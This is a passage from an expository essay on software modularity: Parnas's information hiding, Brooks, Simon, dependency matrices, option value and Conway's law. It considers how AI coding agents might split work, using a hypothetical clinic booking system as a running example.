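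Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. In the researchers' main estimate, AI accounts for a smaller increase, to 1.46 times the earlier output, but the true size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones by the same developer.

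Review was clearly a bottleneck at this company. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the design could have slowly become harder to work with without raising that share.

The records also don't separate design from other work. As He and colleagues acknowledge, a count of pull requests leaves out design work and meetings. If an engineer spends a week deciding how to divide a service and then submits one change, the count goes up by one, whether or not AI shortened that week. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps an older program has more design to understand before anyone can change it safely. But the newer code also used more modern technology, and the researchers could not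 fully separate the two explanations. They also had no measure of how much the extra code accomplished, so they could not tell whether customers found it useful.

Researchers would have to time design work separately to find out how much AI speeds it up. They could ask several teams to build the same system, giving some a finished architecture and others only the client's wishes, and let half the teams in each group use AI. Every team would need to face the same reviewers and pass the same tests. If AI saved the teams without an architecture at least as large a share of their time as it saved the others, that would be good evidence that it speeds up the essential work too.

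## How should a system be cut so that its parts can be built separately?

Parnas argued that it matters a great deal where a program is divided into modules. By 1972, building large programs from modules was standard advice. According to one textbook, separate groups could write and test the modules without confusion about how they would fit together. Parnas noticed that such advice usually left out how to choose the modules. He also noticed that the programs most often cited as problems were already highly modular, so dividing a program into modules was evidently not enough.

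### An index program divided by steps

Parnas's example was a program that makes a keyword-in-context (KWIC) index, in which a reader can look up a title by any of its words. The program takes a list of lines and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. From the line "hiding design decisions", it would print "decisions hiding design", "design decisions hiding" and "hiding design decisions". A good programmer could write this in a week or two, but Parnas asked readers to treat it as a large project, because a real one would be impractical to describe in full.

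He thought most programmers would turn each step of the processing into a module, which gives five:

- Input reads the lines and stores them in memory. It packs four characters into each machine word, the unit of memory the computer handles at once, and keeps a table of where each line starts.
- Circular Shift makes a second table with one entry per shift, giving the number of the line and the place where the shift begins. Counting places in characters, the entries for the example are (1, 1), (1, 8) and (1, 15).
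- Alphabetizing puts these entries in alphabetical order: (1, 15), (1, 8), (1, 1).
- Output follows each entry back to the stored line and prints the shift.
- Master Control runs the other four in turn.

Programmers arrive at this division by drawing a flowchart and making each box a module. Parnas (2002), in *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, wrote that he could warn students against this and watch them do it an hour later. The clinic's booking system is divided the same way, since one agent built the step where a patient makes an appointment and the other built the later step where the patient fails to arrive.

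### The same program divided by decisions

Parnas proposed starting instead from a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change. Each module then conceals one of them, so that no code outside the module depends on it. He called this information hiding. For the index program, it gives six modules:

- Line Storage holds the lines. Code in other modules can't read its memory directly and has to call its functions. For example, CHAR(r, w, c) returns character c of word w in line r.
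- Input reads the lines and calls Line Storage to store them.
- Circular Shifter offers similar functions for the shifts. CSCHAR(3, 1, 1) returns the first character of the first word of the third shift. The programmer who calls it can't tell whether the program stores the shifts or works them out on request.
- Alphabetizer offers ITH(i), which returns the number of the shift that comes i-th in alphabetical order.
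- Output prints the result. To begin the example index, it calls ITH(1), which returns 3, and then fetches the characters of shift 3.
- Master Control does much the same job as before.

The two versions could use the same tables and algorithms, and Parnas pointed out that they might even be identical as running programs. They differ in how the work is divided among the programmers and in what each programmer has to know about the other modules.

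He compared them by listing five decisions that someone might later want to change:

| Decision that changes | Modules affected if divided by steps | Modules affected if divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All five | Line Storage |
| Packing four characters into a machine word | All five | Line Storage |
| Making a table of the shifts instead of storing them in full | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
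| Sorting the whole index once, before printing | Alphabetizing, Output | Alphabetizer |

Making all five changes would take 16 module alterations in the program divided by steps and five in the program divided by information hiding. The comparison favours information hiding by design, because Parnas chose its modules to hide the decisions on his list. If change *i* has probability *pᵢ* and affects *mᵢ* modules, the expected number of alterations is *p₁m₁* + *p₂m₂* and so on. If all five changes are equally likely, the average change affects 3.2 modules in the first program and one in the second. If only the input format changes, the two programs do equally well.

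Information hiding can also slow the program down, since fetching a single character takes a function call or two. Parnas suggested a tool that would replace a function call with the function's own instructions, as compilers now routinely do.

### What the builders have to agree on first

When a team divides the index program by steps, the groups can't start until they have agreed on the table formats. The formats affect how efficiently every module runs, so the groups have to design them together, and Parnas expected this to be a major part of the job. With information hiding, the groups mainly need to agree on the names of the functions and the number and types of their parameters. These decisions are simpler, so separate work can begin much earlier.

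The agreement is longer than this makes it sound. In a 1971 technical report, Parnas wrote out the interfaces in full, including the effect of each function and the error routine to run if, for example, a caller requests a line that does not exist. The definitions of three modules take up six pages, for a program that one person could write in a week or two. Information hiding still requires a specification, but it lets the specification leave out whatever one builder can decide alone and may want to change later.

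Parnas had seen the alternative while working at the electronics company Philips. Over lunch, a compiler writer called Jan asked a database expert called Johan what it meant to "open" a file. Johan took a napkin and drew the layout of a control block, the record in which the system keeps details of the file. Somebody put the napkin in a binder, and other members of Jan's team made copies. Months later, the format changed and nobody updated the napkin. The compiler and the database system then failed to work together, and the teams took some time to find out why.

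Jan and Johan had written down their shared decision. That would have been enough to save the clinic, but it did not save them, because the decision later changed. In *Modularization by Information Hiding*, a set of slides, Parnas concluded that they should have shared a module that hid the control block, and exchanged only a description of its interface. Similarly, if the clinic's booking module offered a function that returns how many minutes ago an appointment started, the second agent would never have to handle a stored time. The first agent could then use local or universal time, and switch between them without telling anybody.

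Parnas tested the idea on a class. He designed a project with five modules and gave each module to a group of four students, who had to write four versions of it using different methods. All the versions of a module had to be interchangeable, so there were 4⁵, or 1,024, possible programs. The students did not know which combinations he would test, so they could rely only on the interface. He picked 25 at random and wrote that they "(eventually) ran". "Eventually" suggests that some needed repairs, and 25 is only about one in forty of the possible programs. Even so, the result is impressive evidence that people can build parts that fit together without knowing how the other parts work. Because Parnas divided the project himself, the test does not show whether the students could have done so.

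### A guide to several hundred modules

In the late 1970s, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory wanted to test information hiding on a realistic system. They could find no sizeable product whose designers had applied it consistently, so they decided to rewrite the flight program of the A-7E, a Navy attack aircraft. The program calculates the aircraft's position and controls the pilot's displays, and the existing version barely fitted in memory and barely kept up with events. The new version would do exactly what the old one did, so the researchers could compare the new methods with the old ones.

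In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, Parnas, Clements and Weiss reported that information hiding could backfire in a large system, a problem that the index program had been too small to reveal. Earlier attempts at information hiding had produced between 5 and 20 modules, but their system would have hundreds. A programmer can easily tell which modules a change will affect when there are 25 or fewer, but when there are hundreds, most programmers know nothing about the inside of most modules and would have to search through many documents to find the right one.

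Their solution was to arrange the modules in a tree and describe it in a written guide. There are three modules at the top:

- The hardware-hiding module contains the programs that need to change if the Navy replaces a piece of equipment.
- The behaviour-hiding module contains those that need to change if the requirements for the aircraft's behaviour change.
- The software decision module contains choices that the designers made for themselves, such as algorithms.

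Each of these splits into smaller modules in the same way. If the Navy fits a new sensor for the angle at which air meets the aircraft, a programmer can follow the tree down to the one small module that reads that sensor. Another module hides how the program represents speeds and distances, so other programmers specify a unit only when they need a plain number. A shared module like that might have prevented the unit mismatch that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter.

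The *A-7E Software Module Guide* (Britton and Parnas, 1981) was less than 30 pages long and was the only document that every implementer had to read. Britton and Parnas wrote that it prescribed the structure as well as describing it, so a change became official only when it appeared there. When the team had tried working without a guide, some responsibilities had ended up in two modules and others in none. When rushing to meet a deadline, the team sometimes described what a module did instead of what it hid, which produced modules with no clear responsibilities, and they had to revise the design.

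A guide also preserves the reasons for a structure. Parnas later found firms where maintenance programmers had undone good decisions that made no sense to them because nobody had explained the design. When he told one listener what a structure had been good for, the man said it was too bad they had changed it.

The project's evidence is limited. The guide had been used for several years and had needed few changes, and newcomers learned the structure without taking up much of their colleagues' time. But there was still no running program, so Parnas and colleagues called their conclusions tentative. The guide had proved useful for organising the design work, but they couldn't yet show that the program was easier to change or fast enough for use in flight.

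The implementers did not know how most modules worked, but they had all read the same thirty-page guide and could look up where any responsibility belonged. A guide of that length is roughly 20,000 tokens, or 2% of a million-token context window, so an AI agent could read it before every task, even in a project whose code is far too long for it to read. Somebody would still have to write the guide and keep it correct.

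### What Brooks conceded

On OS/360, every programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which contained all the project's documents. It was about five feet thick before the project was six months old, and about 150 pages of changes arrived each day. In 1975, Brooks contrasted this with Parnas's view that programmers work best if they don't see the details of other people's parts. Brooks agreed that precise interfaces were sound design, but he called depending on perfect ones "a recipe for disaster". He argued that interfaces contain mistakes, which a good information system exposes and gets people to correct.

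Twenty years later, Brooks wrote that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". He had come to think that information hiding was the only way to raise the level of software design. It coped well with change and would let programmers assemble systems from large ready-made pieces instead of writing every statement themselves. He still thought that either approach could end in disaster. A programmer who can't see the other side of an interface may misunderstand what it does, which leads to bugs.

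Brooks conceded a point about how much each builder should see, not about whether a system needs an architect. In the 1975 chapter that contains the original objection, he gave every programming team a technical director, who identifies the parts of the design and sketches its internal structure. He thought a director on a larger project could not delegate this work without harming the system's conceptual integrity, and he did not withdraw that view in the 1995 passage. The chapter with the concession also has a section called "The Central Argument: Conceptual Integrity and the Architect", according to the contents list from Cisco Press.

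If anything, the concession gives the architect more to do. Programmers who see only their own module and its interfaces have much less chance of noticing a bad division and complaining about it than those who could read the whole OS/360 workbook, so they depend more on whoever drew the boundaries.

Brooks's original objection also seems stronger than he later allowed, because "hiding" can mean two things: that the code in one module must not depend on the inside of another, or that the person writing it must not see the inside of another. Changes stay within one module as long as the code obeys the first rule. The second rule helps enforce the first, since people tend to use whatever they can see, as Jan's team did with the napkin, but it also stops them from spotting mistakes. In the clinic, an agent that could read the booking code might have noticed that the times were local. A team could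 let every agent read everything and have an automated check reject any code that bypasses an interface.

### Decisions that no single module can contain

Some decisions, such as those about speed, affect the whole system however well a designer divides it. Brooks described a programmer who slows down a function that swaps pieces of a program in and out of memory because, according to statistics, programs rarely need it. Meanwhile, a colleague is designing a major part of the operating system that depends on this function being fast. The function's name and results have not changed, so a specification that lists only those would not reveal the problem. Brooks thought someone had to weigh how such a change would affect the whole system.

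Suppose the clinic wants its booking page to appear within one second, and five modules have to run in turn to produce it. The architect can give each module 200 milliseconds. If one needs 400, the other four must each finish in 150. Nobody who is responsible for only one module can decide this alone.

Error handling has the same difficulty. In the index program, Line Storage can detect that a caller has requested a line that doesn't exist, but only the programmer who wrote the calling code can say what should happen next. In the A-7E design, every module's interface listed the things that could go wrong. Britton and Parnas planned for every module's development version to check for these and report them. They also expected to remove many of the checks from the version that would fly, because all the modules shared the aircraft's computer, which had too little memory.

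Even information about hardware could not always be confined to one module. A new device should require changes only to the module that controls it. But pilots and mechanics need to know when a device has failed, and the details of a failure depend on the device. Parnas and colleagues labelled the modules that passed on such details "restricted" and limited their use, since any program that used them might have to change along with the hardware.

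Information hiding only partly works for security. The clinic could put the rules about who may see a patient's record in one module, and change them without touching anything else. But every module that displays, prints or emails a record has to call that module. If the agent that builds the reminders forgets to, patients' details may leak even though the security module works correctly. The requirement to check can't be hidden inside one module, so someone has to set it for every module in advance. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark later called rules of this kind design rules.

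### Who can find the right division?

Information hiding requires a designer to predict which decisions will change. Parnas and colleagues wrote that this takes experience, and perhaps knowledge of the application and the hardware. For the A-7E, they assumed that the Navy would keep replacing devices one at a time. If it replaced all the hardware at once, a good deal of work might have to move from one module to another.

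Parnas admitted that he had expected some facts to change and later learned that there were fundamental reasons why they wouldn't. People also make the opposite mistake, such as assuming that local telephone numbers will always have the same length. Parnas had a mathematical version of his rule, based on Claude Shannon's theory of information, in which a better interface contains less information. But calculating this requires the probability of each change, and Parnas said that "we never have such data".

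His own example contained two mistakes. In the one he reported in the 1972 paper, the specification of Circular Shifter fixed the order of the shifts, putting all the shifts of line 1 before those of line 2. This ruled out a version that produces the shifts in alphabetical order from the start and leaves Alphabetizer nothing to do.

The other flaw took much longer to become known. Every module's author knew that the data were words made of characters, so the program had to sort the shifts by comparing characters, which is slow. Sorting the individual words once and numbering them would be faster. In the example, "decisions" becomes 1, "design" becomes 2 and "hiding" becomes 3. The three shifts are then 3-2-1, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2, and sorting these numerically gives the right alphabetical order. But with the interfaces he had chosen, Parnas could not confine this improvement to one module. In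 2002, thirty years after he published the example, he wrote that only one person had ever noticed the flaw.

Seeing the whole design is therefore not enough to get the division right, because Parnas could see all of this very small program. But a good division can cope with changes nobody predicted. Parnas also described a program that carries out Markov algorithms, which are lists of rules for replacing one piece of text with another. Such a program can be an interpreter, which applies the rules directly, or a compiler, which translates them into machine code first. His team had not set out to compare the two, but found that their modules suited both. Switching would mainly mean changing the module that interprets the rules.

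It is less clear that one person must see the whole. Someone who works with a particular sensor may be the best judge of how it will change, and the A-7E designers held formal reviews to gather such knowledge from others. But a prediction about one part is not enough to decide where the boundary should go. Johan may well have expected the control block to change, while Jan knew what the compiler needed from it, and a good interface required both pieces of knowledge. When a decision affects only two modules, the two people responsible can combine what they know by talking to each other. But the clinic's time convention affects bookings, no-shows and reminders, and probably bills and reports, so whoever decides where to put it needs to know about most of the system.

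Information hiding is a strong argument that builders can do good work while knowing little about the whole system, as long as somebody has divided it well and settled the decisions that affect every module. It does not show that such builders could find that division themselves. In the index program and the class project, the designer could see every part. The A-7E team developed its division over several years, with a shared written overview. None of these projects tested whether people who each saw only one part could negotiate a good division.

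## When does a system have no clean cut?

Parnas assumed that a designer with enough foresight could find a good division, but some systems may not have one. If each part strongly affects most of the others, any boundary will separate parts that belong together. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon asked what complex systems in nature and society have in common, and writers on modularity still build on his answer.

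### Two watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he answers a call, only the unit he is working on falls apart.

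Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call while either man adds a part. To finish a watch, Tempus must add 1,000 parts without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora has 111 units to complete (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch), but he finishes each at the first attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora.

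An exact calculation gives a ratio of about 2,000. On average, a watchmaker has to add (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 parts to complete a unit of *n* parts. Tempus therefore adds about 2.3 million parts per watch, while Hora adds 10.6 per unit, or about 1,170 per watch. Simon's figure is higher because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and use all ten.

Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If the chance of a call is 0.1% instead of 1%, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. In software, a call could stand for anything that makes a builder throw away unfinished work, such as a change in the requirements.

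But when the parable begins, Hora has already solved the main difficulty, which is finding a way to make a watch out of units that hold together on their own. Tempus could not have saved his business by dividing his watch into groups of ten parts, because the groups would have fallen apart.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions inside its subsystems are strong and those between subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

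In the short run, then, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. A team would like software modules to work the same way, so that the builder of one module could ignore the others most of the time and would need only a short summary of them, the interface.

Simon wrote that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all thinkable systems but common in nature. He explained this with his parable of the watchmakers. Complex things built from stable smaller things have had time to evolve, while most others have not. This explanation is less reassuring for programmers, who can make any two parts of a program depend on each other with a line of code.

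Software also differs from the building because a weak link between its parts can have a large effect. A little heat through a wall changes the next room's temperature only a little, but the clinic's two agents shared only a start time, and that was enough to cause a double booking. Two modules can have very few connections and still be impossible to build separately until someone settles what those connections mean.

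Another of Simon's examples shows why separate parts make a design easier to find. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because each dial can be set separately. Automated tests are meant to give the same kind of signal for each part of a program. They stop working if changing one part changes what is correct for another, as in the clinic, where both agents' tests passed.

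In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), the architect Christopher Alexander proposed using such interactions to divide a design. The designer lists all the requirements, links those that affect each other, and groups them so that as few links as possible run between groups. For the clinic, "free the slot if the patient is late" would go with "offer free slots to people on the waiting list", because a change to either affects the other. "Print bills on the clinic's letterhead" could go in almost any group. The method depends on the designer knowing the links, and in a new system many of them are unknown.

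### A map of the dependencies

Engineers record such links in a design structure matrix, a table in which every part has a row and a column. A mark means that the part in the row depends on the part in the column. Suppose the clinic's system has grown to five parts:

| | Bookings | No-shows | Patients | Reminders | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bookings** | – | | x | | x |
| **No-shows** | x | – | | | |
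| **Patients** | | | – | | |
| **Reminders** | x | | x | – | |
| **Waiting list** | | x | | | – |

Bookings needs the patients' details and must check which slots the waiting list has already reserved. No-shows needs the start times from Bookings. The waiting list needs a notification from No-shows when a slot becomes free. Reminders needs the appointments and the patients' telephone numbers.

The order of the parts is alphabetical, which hides the structure. The next step is to reorder them so that, as far as possible, each part depends only on parts above it:

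| | Patients | Bookings | No-shows | Waiting list | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | – | | | | |
| **Bookings** | x | – | | x | |
| **No-shows** | | x | – | | |
| **Waiting list** | | | x | – | |
| **Reminders** | x | x | | | – |

A team could settle Patients first and Reminders last, but every order leaves a mark above the diagonal because Bookings depends on the waiting list, which depends on No-shows, which depends on Bookings. Whichever of the three comes first relies on one that comes later, so the three have to go to one builder or to builders who keep talking to each other.

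The matrix also gives the system's propagation cost, which is the share of the system that an average change can reach, directly or through other parts, counting the part where it starts. A change to Patients can reach all five parts. A change to any of the three parts in the loop can reach four, and a change to Reminders can reach only Reminders. That makes 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 18 out of a possible 25, or 72%.

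Suppose that the waiting list has to reserve a slot through Bookings before offering it to anyone. The waiting list then depends on Bookings instead of the other way round, which removes the loop but leaves six marks in the matrix. A change to No-shows now reaches two parts and a change to the waiting list reaches one, which brings the total down to 13 and the propagation cost to 52%. The same number of dependencies can therefore spread changes more or less widely, depending on how they are arranged.

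Each builder would know only one row of this matrix, and the loop can't be seen from any single row. A program can find it by collecting the rows and searching for loops, so no person has to know the whole design. Breaking the loop is harder to automate. It took a new rule about who may reserve a slot, which changed what two of the parts do. Someone had to think of the rule and get both builders to follow it.

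Cai and Sullivan (2004), in *Software Design Spaces*, complained that it is often hard to know what a mark in a matrix means or whether it belongs there. A matrix also records dependencies only in pairs. In Parnas's index program, for example, storing every circular shift in full makes sense if the computer has a large memory or if the input is small. A matrix can show that the choice depends on memory size and input size, but not that either condition alone is enough. Cai and Sullivan proposed writing the conditions as logical rules and computing the matrix from them. They also proved that this computation is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

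### Mozilla's redesign

A loop in a matrix may come from the problem itself or only from how somebody chose to solve it. The web browser Mozilla provides some evidence about which is more common. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, mapped the dependencies between source files in Mozilla and Linux and compared measures including propagation cost. Netscape had developed Mozilla as a commercial product before releasing the code, whereas Linux was an open-source project.

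Linux was significantly more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than the old one and also more modular than Linux. Since the new version was still a web browser, much of the coupling in the first must have come from its design rather than from what a browser has to do.

*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* compares only two products, one of them before and after a redesign, and its published version calls the results exploratory. An operating system and a browser do different jobs, so comparing them is weaker evidence about good design than comparing Mozilla before and after its redesign. A lower propagation cost means that a change can reach fewer files, but not necessarily that changes took less work or that the remaining dependencies were harmless.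 The researchers traced dependencies through function calls, and a matrix of those calls for the clinic would look the same whether or not its two agents agreed on a time zone.

Still, Mozilla is an encouraging case for anyone facing a system that seems impossible to divide. Its redesigners did have a large advantage, because they could study a working browser and see which files depended on which.

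### Deciding the shared things first

In *Design Rules* (2000), Baldwin and Clark gave the general method for breaking such dependencies. If one programmer's algorithm relies on how another programmer stores the data, somebody settles on an interface to the data beforehand, called a design rule, and both programmers rely on that instead. Cai and Sullivan summarise the idea as independence "modulo design rules", meaning that the modules are independent as long as they all obey the rules.

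The same technique removed the loop in the clinic's system, and Parnas's information hiding is a way to choose which decisions to keep out of the rules. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give three reasons for dividing a system this way: it makes complexity manageable, it lets people work in parallel, and it prepares the system for an uncertain future. Their main contribution was to put a value on the third by treating each module as an option, a right that its holder may use but doesn't have to.

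When a team redesigns something, it can keep the old version if the new one is worse. For example, a new booking part might save the clinic's staff ten minutes a day, while a new no-show part would add ten minutes of work. The clinic gains nothing if it has to replace both together, but if it can replace them separately, it can adopt the new booking part, keep the old no-show part and save ten minutes a day.

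To calculate the gain, let the value of a redesign, compared with the existing system, be normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Half of all redesigns are then worse and the team discards them. The expected gain is the average of the positive half, counting the discarded designs as zero:

σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Now split the system into *j* equal modules. If their values are independent and add up to the value of the whole, each has a variance of σ²/*j* and a standard deviation of σ/√*j*. Each module is worth about 0.4σ/√*j* as an option, and there are *j* of them:

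*j* × 0.4σ/√*j* = 0.4σ√*j*

Splitting the design into *j* modules therefore multiplies its option value by √*j*, so four modules double the value and sixteen quadruple it.

On its own, this result would recommend dividing forever, but dividing has costs. Someone has to work out the design rules and teach them to everybody, and someone has to test the modules. Take σ = 100, and suppose that writing the rules costs 20 and that testing costs 5 per module. These costs are invented, but they show how the balance changes:

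| Modules | Option value | Cost of rules | Cost of testing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 16 | 160 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 64 | 320 | 20 | 320 | −20 |

With these costs, sixteen modules is the best number. If the rules cost 50 instead of 20, splitting the system into four modules would be worth less than leaving it whole. If the rules leave gaps, the team must test the modules in combination as well as separately. Parnas's class project had 1,024 combinations with only five modules.

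The formula's assumptions, which together amount to assuming a clean cut, matter even more than the costs. They are that splitting a system does not reduce what a redesign could achieve, that a good new version of one module is equally good whatever happens in the others, and that the team can tell which version of a module is better by looking at that module alone.

The model gives one reason why cheap coding agents should make good divisions more valuable. A team that writes two new versions of a module and keeps the best of those and the old one can expect a gain of about 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.4 for one new version. Few teams of people would write every module twice, but agents might do it at little expense. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Baldwin and Clark let the net value of a module depend on its technical potential, the cost of experimenting with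 it, and its visibility to the rest of the system. A second version of a module that many others depend on is still expensive, even if the code is cheap, because those modules may have to change too.

### Too many modules or too few

Teams rarely know the true structure of a system when they divide it, so it is useful to know which mistake in dividing it is worse. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) introduces the problem with Intel's Itanium processor. The project team of up to 500 people split into groups, each designing one piece of the chip without knowing exactly how the pieces would fit together. When a manager put the pieces together for the first time in mid-1996, they were far too big for the chip. A new manufacturing process solved that but delayed the project by a few months. The engineers then tried to speed up the slowest signals with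 small changes to individual pieces, and found that one such change could disrupt the work of several hundred other people.

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated this kind of problem. Their main model has 30 decisions, each with two settings. The decisions fall into five true groups of six, with many dependencies inside each group and a few between groups. Each decision contributes a score between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each combination of its own setting and the settings of the decisions it depends on. A design's performance is the average of the 30 scores, so a random design gets about 0.5.

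The simulated designers don't know the true groups, so they divide the decisions into some number of equal modules. In each period, they pick one decision at random from each module and change its setting if that would raise the module's own average score, ignoring the effect on other modules.

With the correct five modules, average performance over 100 runs levelled off at 0.680. With everything in a single module, it was 0.663 after 100 periods but kept improving, reaching about 0.685 by period 1,000. Improvement was slow because the undivided design could try only one change at a time instead of five. With 30 modules of one decision each, performance stopped improving after about ten periods and fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Each module kept making changes that raised its own score but lowered another module's, and the other modules then changed in response.

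Using too few modules therefore slowed the design's improvement, and using too many prevented most of it. Designs with ten or more modules did significantly worse than the correct five-module design. Designs with three or six modules did about as well as the correct one. The six-module result is surprising because Ethiraj and Levinthal's rule for filling the modules split all five true groups. A team apparently doesn't need exactly the right boundaries, as long as most of the decisions that affect each other stay together.

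The result mostly held when companies could also copy whole modules from each other. The correct division reached 0.718 and most of the others between 0.69 and 0.71, but the designs with 15 and 30 modules improved only slightly on their starting point. Dividing too much was the smaller mistake only when companies could improve solely by copying, with no changes inside modules. Ethiraj and Levinthal found it hard to think of real cases like that.

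Most software projects test a change against the whole system before adopting it, but in the model nobody does this when there are several modules. A team that did could reject the changes that cause the cycling, although Ethiraj and Levinthal expected the extra testing and integration to use up the time that a finer division had saved. The model also contains no communication between modules, and its scores are random numbers, so it can't be used to work out how many modules a real program should have. Still, it gives a reason to doubt the usual advice to make every agent's task as small as possible. Small tasks are easy to specify and check, but if they are smaller than the natural groups in the problem, each agent will judge its work by a misleading score.

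### Why the first version is the hardest

Trying every possible division is impractical for all but tiny systems. Five parts can be grouped into modules in 52 ways, ten parts in about 116,000 ways, and 30 parts in more than 10²³ ways. Designers rely on experience and rules of thumb instead, and Ethiraj and Levinthal describe the resulting modules as "guesses about appropriate decompositions".

Guesses about where to divide a system improve once a version of it exists. Mozilla's redesigners had a working browser, and the A-7E team was rewriting a flight program whose behaviour it already knew. A design structure matrix can be extracted from an existing program's code, but for an unbuilt program the designers have to predict the dependencies. They are likely to miss the ones that cause the most trouble, because they would have made a rule for any they knew about. The first version of a new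 kind of system should therefore be the hardest to divide. None of these studies tested that directly, but it fits what happened with Itanium.

Most programs are of a kind that people have built before. Thousands of teams have built booking systems, for example, so an agent asked to divide one can draw on the boundaries those teams found.

For an unfamiliar system, the simulations support starting with a few large modules, or only one, and dividing further once the dependencies are visible. Agents make this more practical because a rough, throwaway version costs much less than it did when people had to write it. If even a rough version is too large for one agent, somebody has to draw the boundaries early and should expect to move them. Moving a boundary is an architectural decision that affects the builders on both sides.

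## Do systems copy the communication structure of their makers?

Builders on two sides of a boundary can move it only if they can communicate. Melvin Conway thought this shaped whole systems. *How Do Committees Invent?* claimed that organisations are "constrained to produce designs which are copies of" their own communication structures. The Harvard Business Review rejected the paper in 1967 because, as Conway recalled, he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine Datamation published it the next year, and Brooks later named the idea Conway's law.

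### Conway's argument

Conway drew a system as circles joined by lines, where each circle is a part and each line is an interface. An organisation can be drawn the same way, with groups of designers as circles and communication channels as lines.

If two parts of a system share an interface, the groups that designed them must have agreed on it, so they must have had a communication channel. If the parts share no interface, the groups had nothing to negotiate. So when we replace each part with the group that designed it, every interface corresponds to a channel between two groups or falls inside a single group. Mathematicians call a map that preserves structure like this a homomorphism. The drawings of the system and the organisation are identical when every part has its own group. When one group designs several parts, those parts merge into a single point in the drawing of the organisation.

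The argument is fairly convincing for existing interfaces, because parts rarely fit together by chance. But "channel" has to be defined broadly enough to include published standards, which let a web browser display a page written by someone its developers have never met.

The other half of Conway's claim, that parts with no interface between them come from groups that don't communicate, is weaker. Groups that design unconnected parts may still talk to each other. Conway admitted in a note that his claim might be trivial, depending on what "negotiation" means.

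Without that half, an organisation's channels limit its possible designs but don't determine which one it produces. Suppose each of four groups designs one part. There are six pairs of parts, and each pair may or may not have an interface, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of interfaces. All 64 are available if every pair of groups can talk, but only 2³ = 8 are available if just three pairs can. A small group that talks freely therefore won't necessarily produce a design that copies its communication structure.

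Conway's best-known example concerns eight people at a research organisation who had to write two compilers. Their managers estimated how difficult each job was and put five people on the COBOL compiler and three on the ALGOL one. The finished COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. But the managers presumably assigned more people to the job they thought was bigger, and a bigger job might have needed more phases however many people worked on it.

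### Assigning the work is already design

A less quoted point of Conway's matters more for AI agents. Before a manager can assign work to groups, somebody needs a rough idea of the parts. Assigning the work then fixes that idea, because designs that need a communication channel the organisation lacks are no longer practical. Each further delegation rules out more designs. Conway concluded that no design group can be "both organized and unbiased".

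In the clinic, the orchestrator gave bookings to one agent and no-shows to another. This split the work into two parts and meant start times had to pass between them, before anyone had thought about how to store a time. Neither agent could propose a single part that follows an appointment from booking to arrival, which might have been the better design.

Conway also used this to explain why large systems fall apart. The first designer is tempted to delegate when the system becomes almost too complex to understand. Managers encourage this because they will be blamed if they miss a deadline with staff to spare. With so many people involved, the organisation has to restrict who talks to whom, and the design breaks up along the same lines. Conway suspected that the most common cause of bad designs was a design organisation that needed something to do. Brooks's 150 implementers fit this description,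 since they would otherwise have had no work for ten months.

Conway advised organising designers according to their need to communicate. But that need depends on the design, and the first design is almost never the best one, so he also wanted organisations to stay small and easy to rearrange.

### Matched pairs of products

For a long time the evidence for Conway's law was mostly anecdotal. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures*, tested it by comparing products that do the same job but come from different kinds of organisation. Some were open-source projects with many scattered volunteers, and others were built by small teams that worked closely together, usually in one company. If Conway was right, the scattered volunteers should have produced more modular software.

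The researchers used the same method as in their comparison of Mozilla and Linux. The table gives each product's propagation cost, the share of the system that an average change can reach:

| Type of product | Loosely organised | Tightly organised |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
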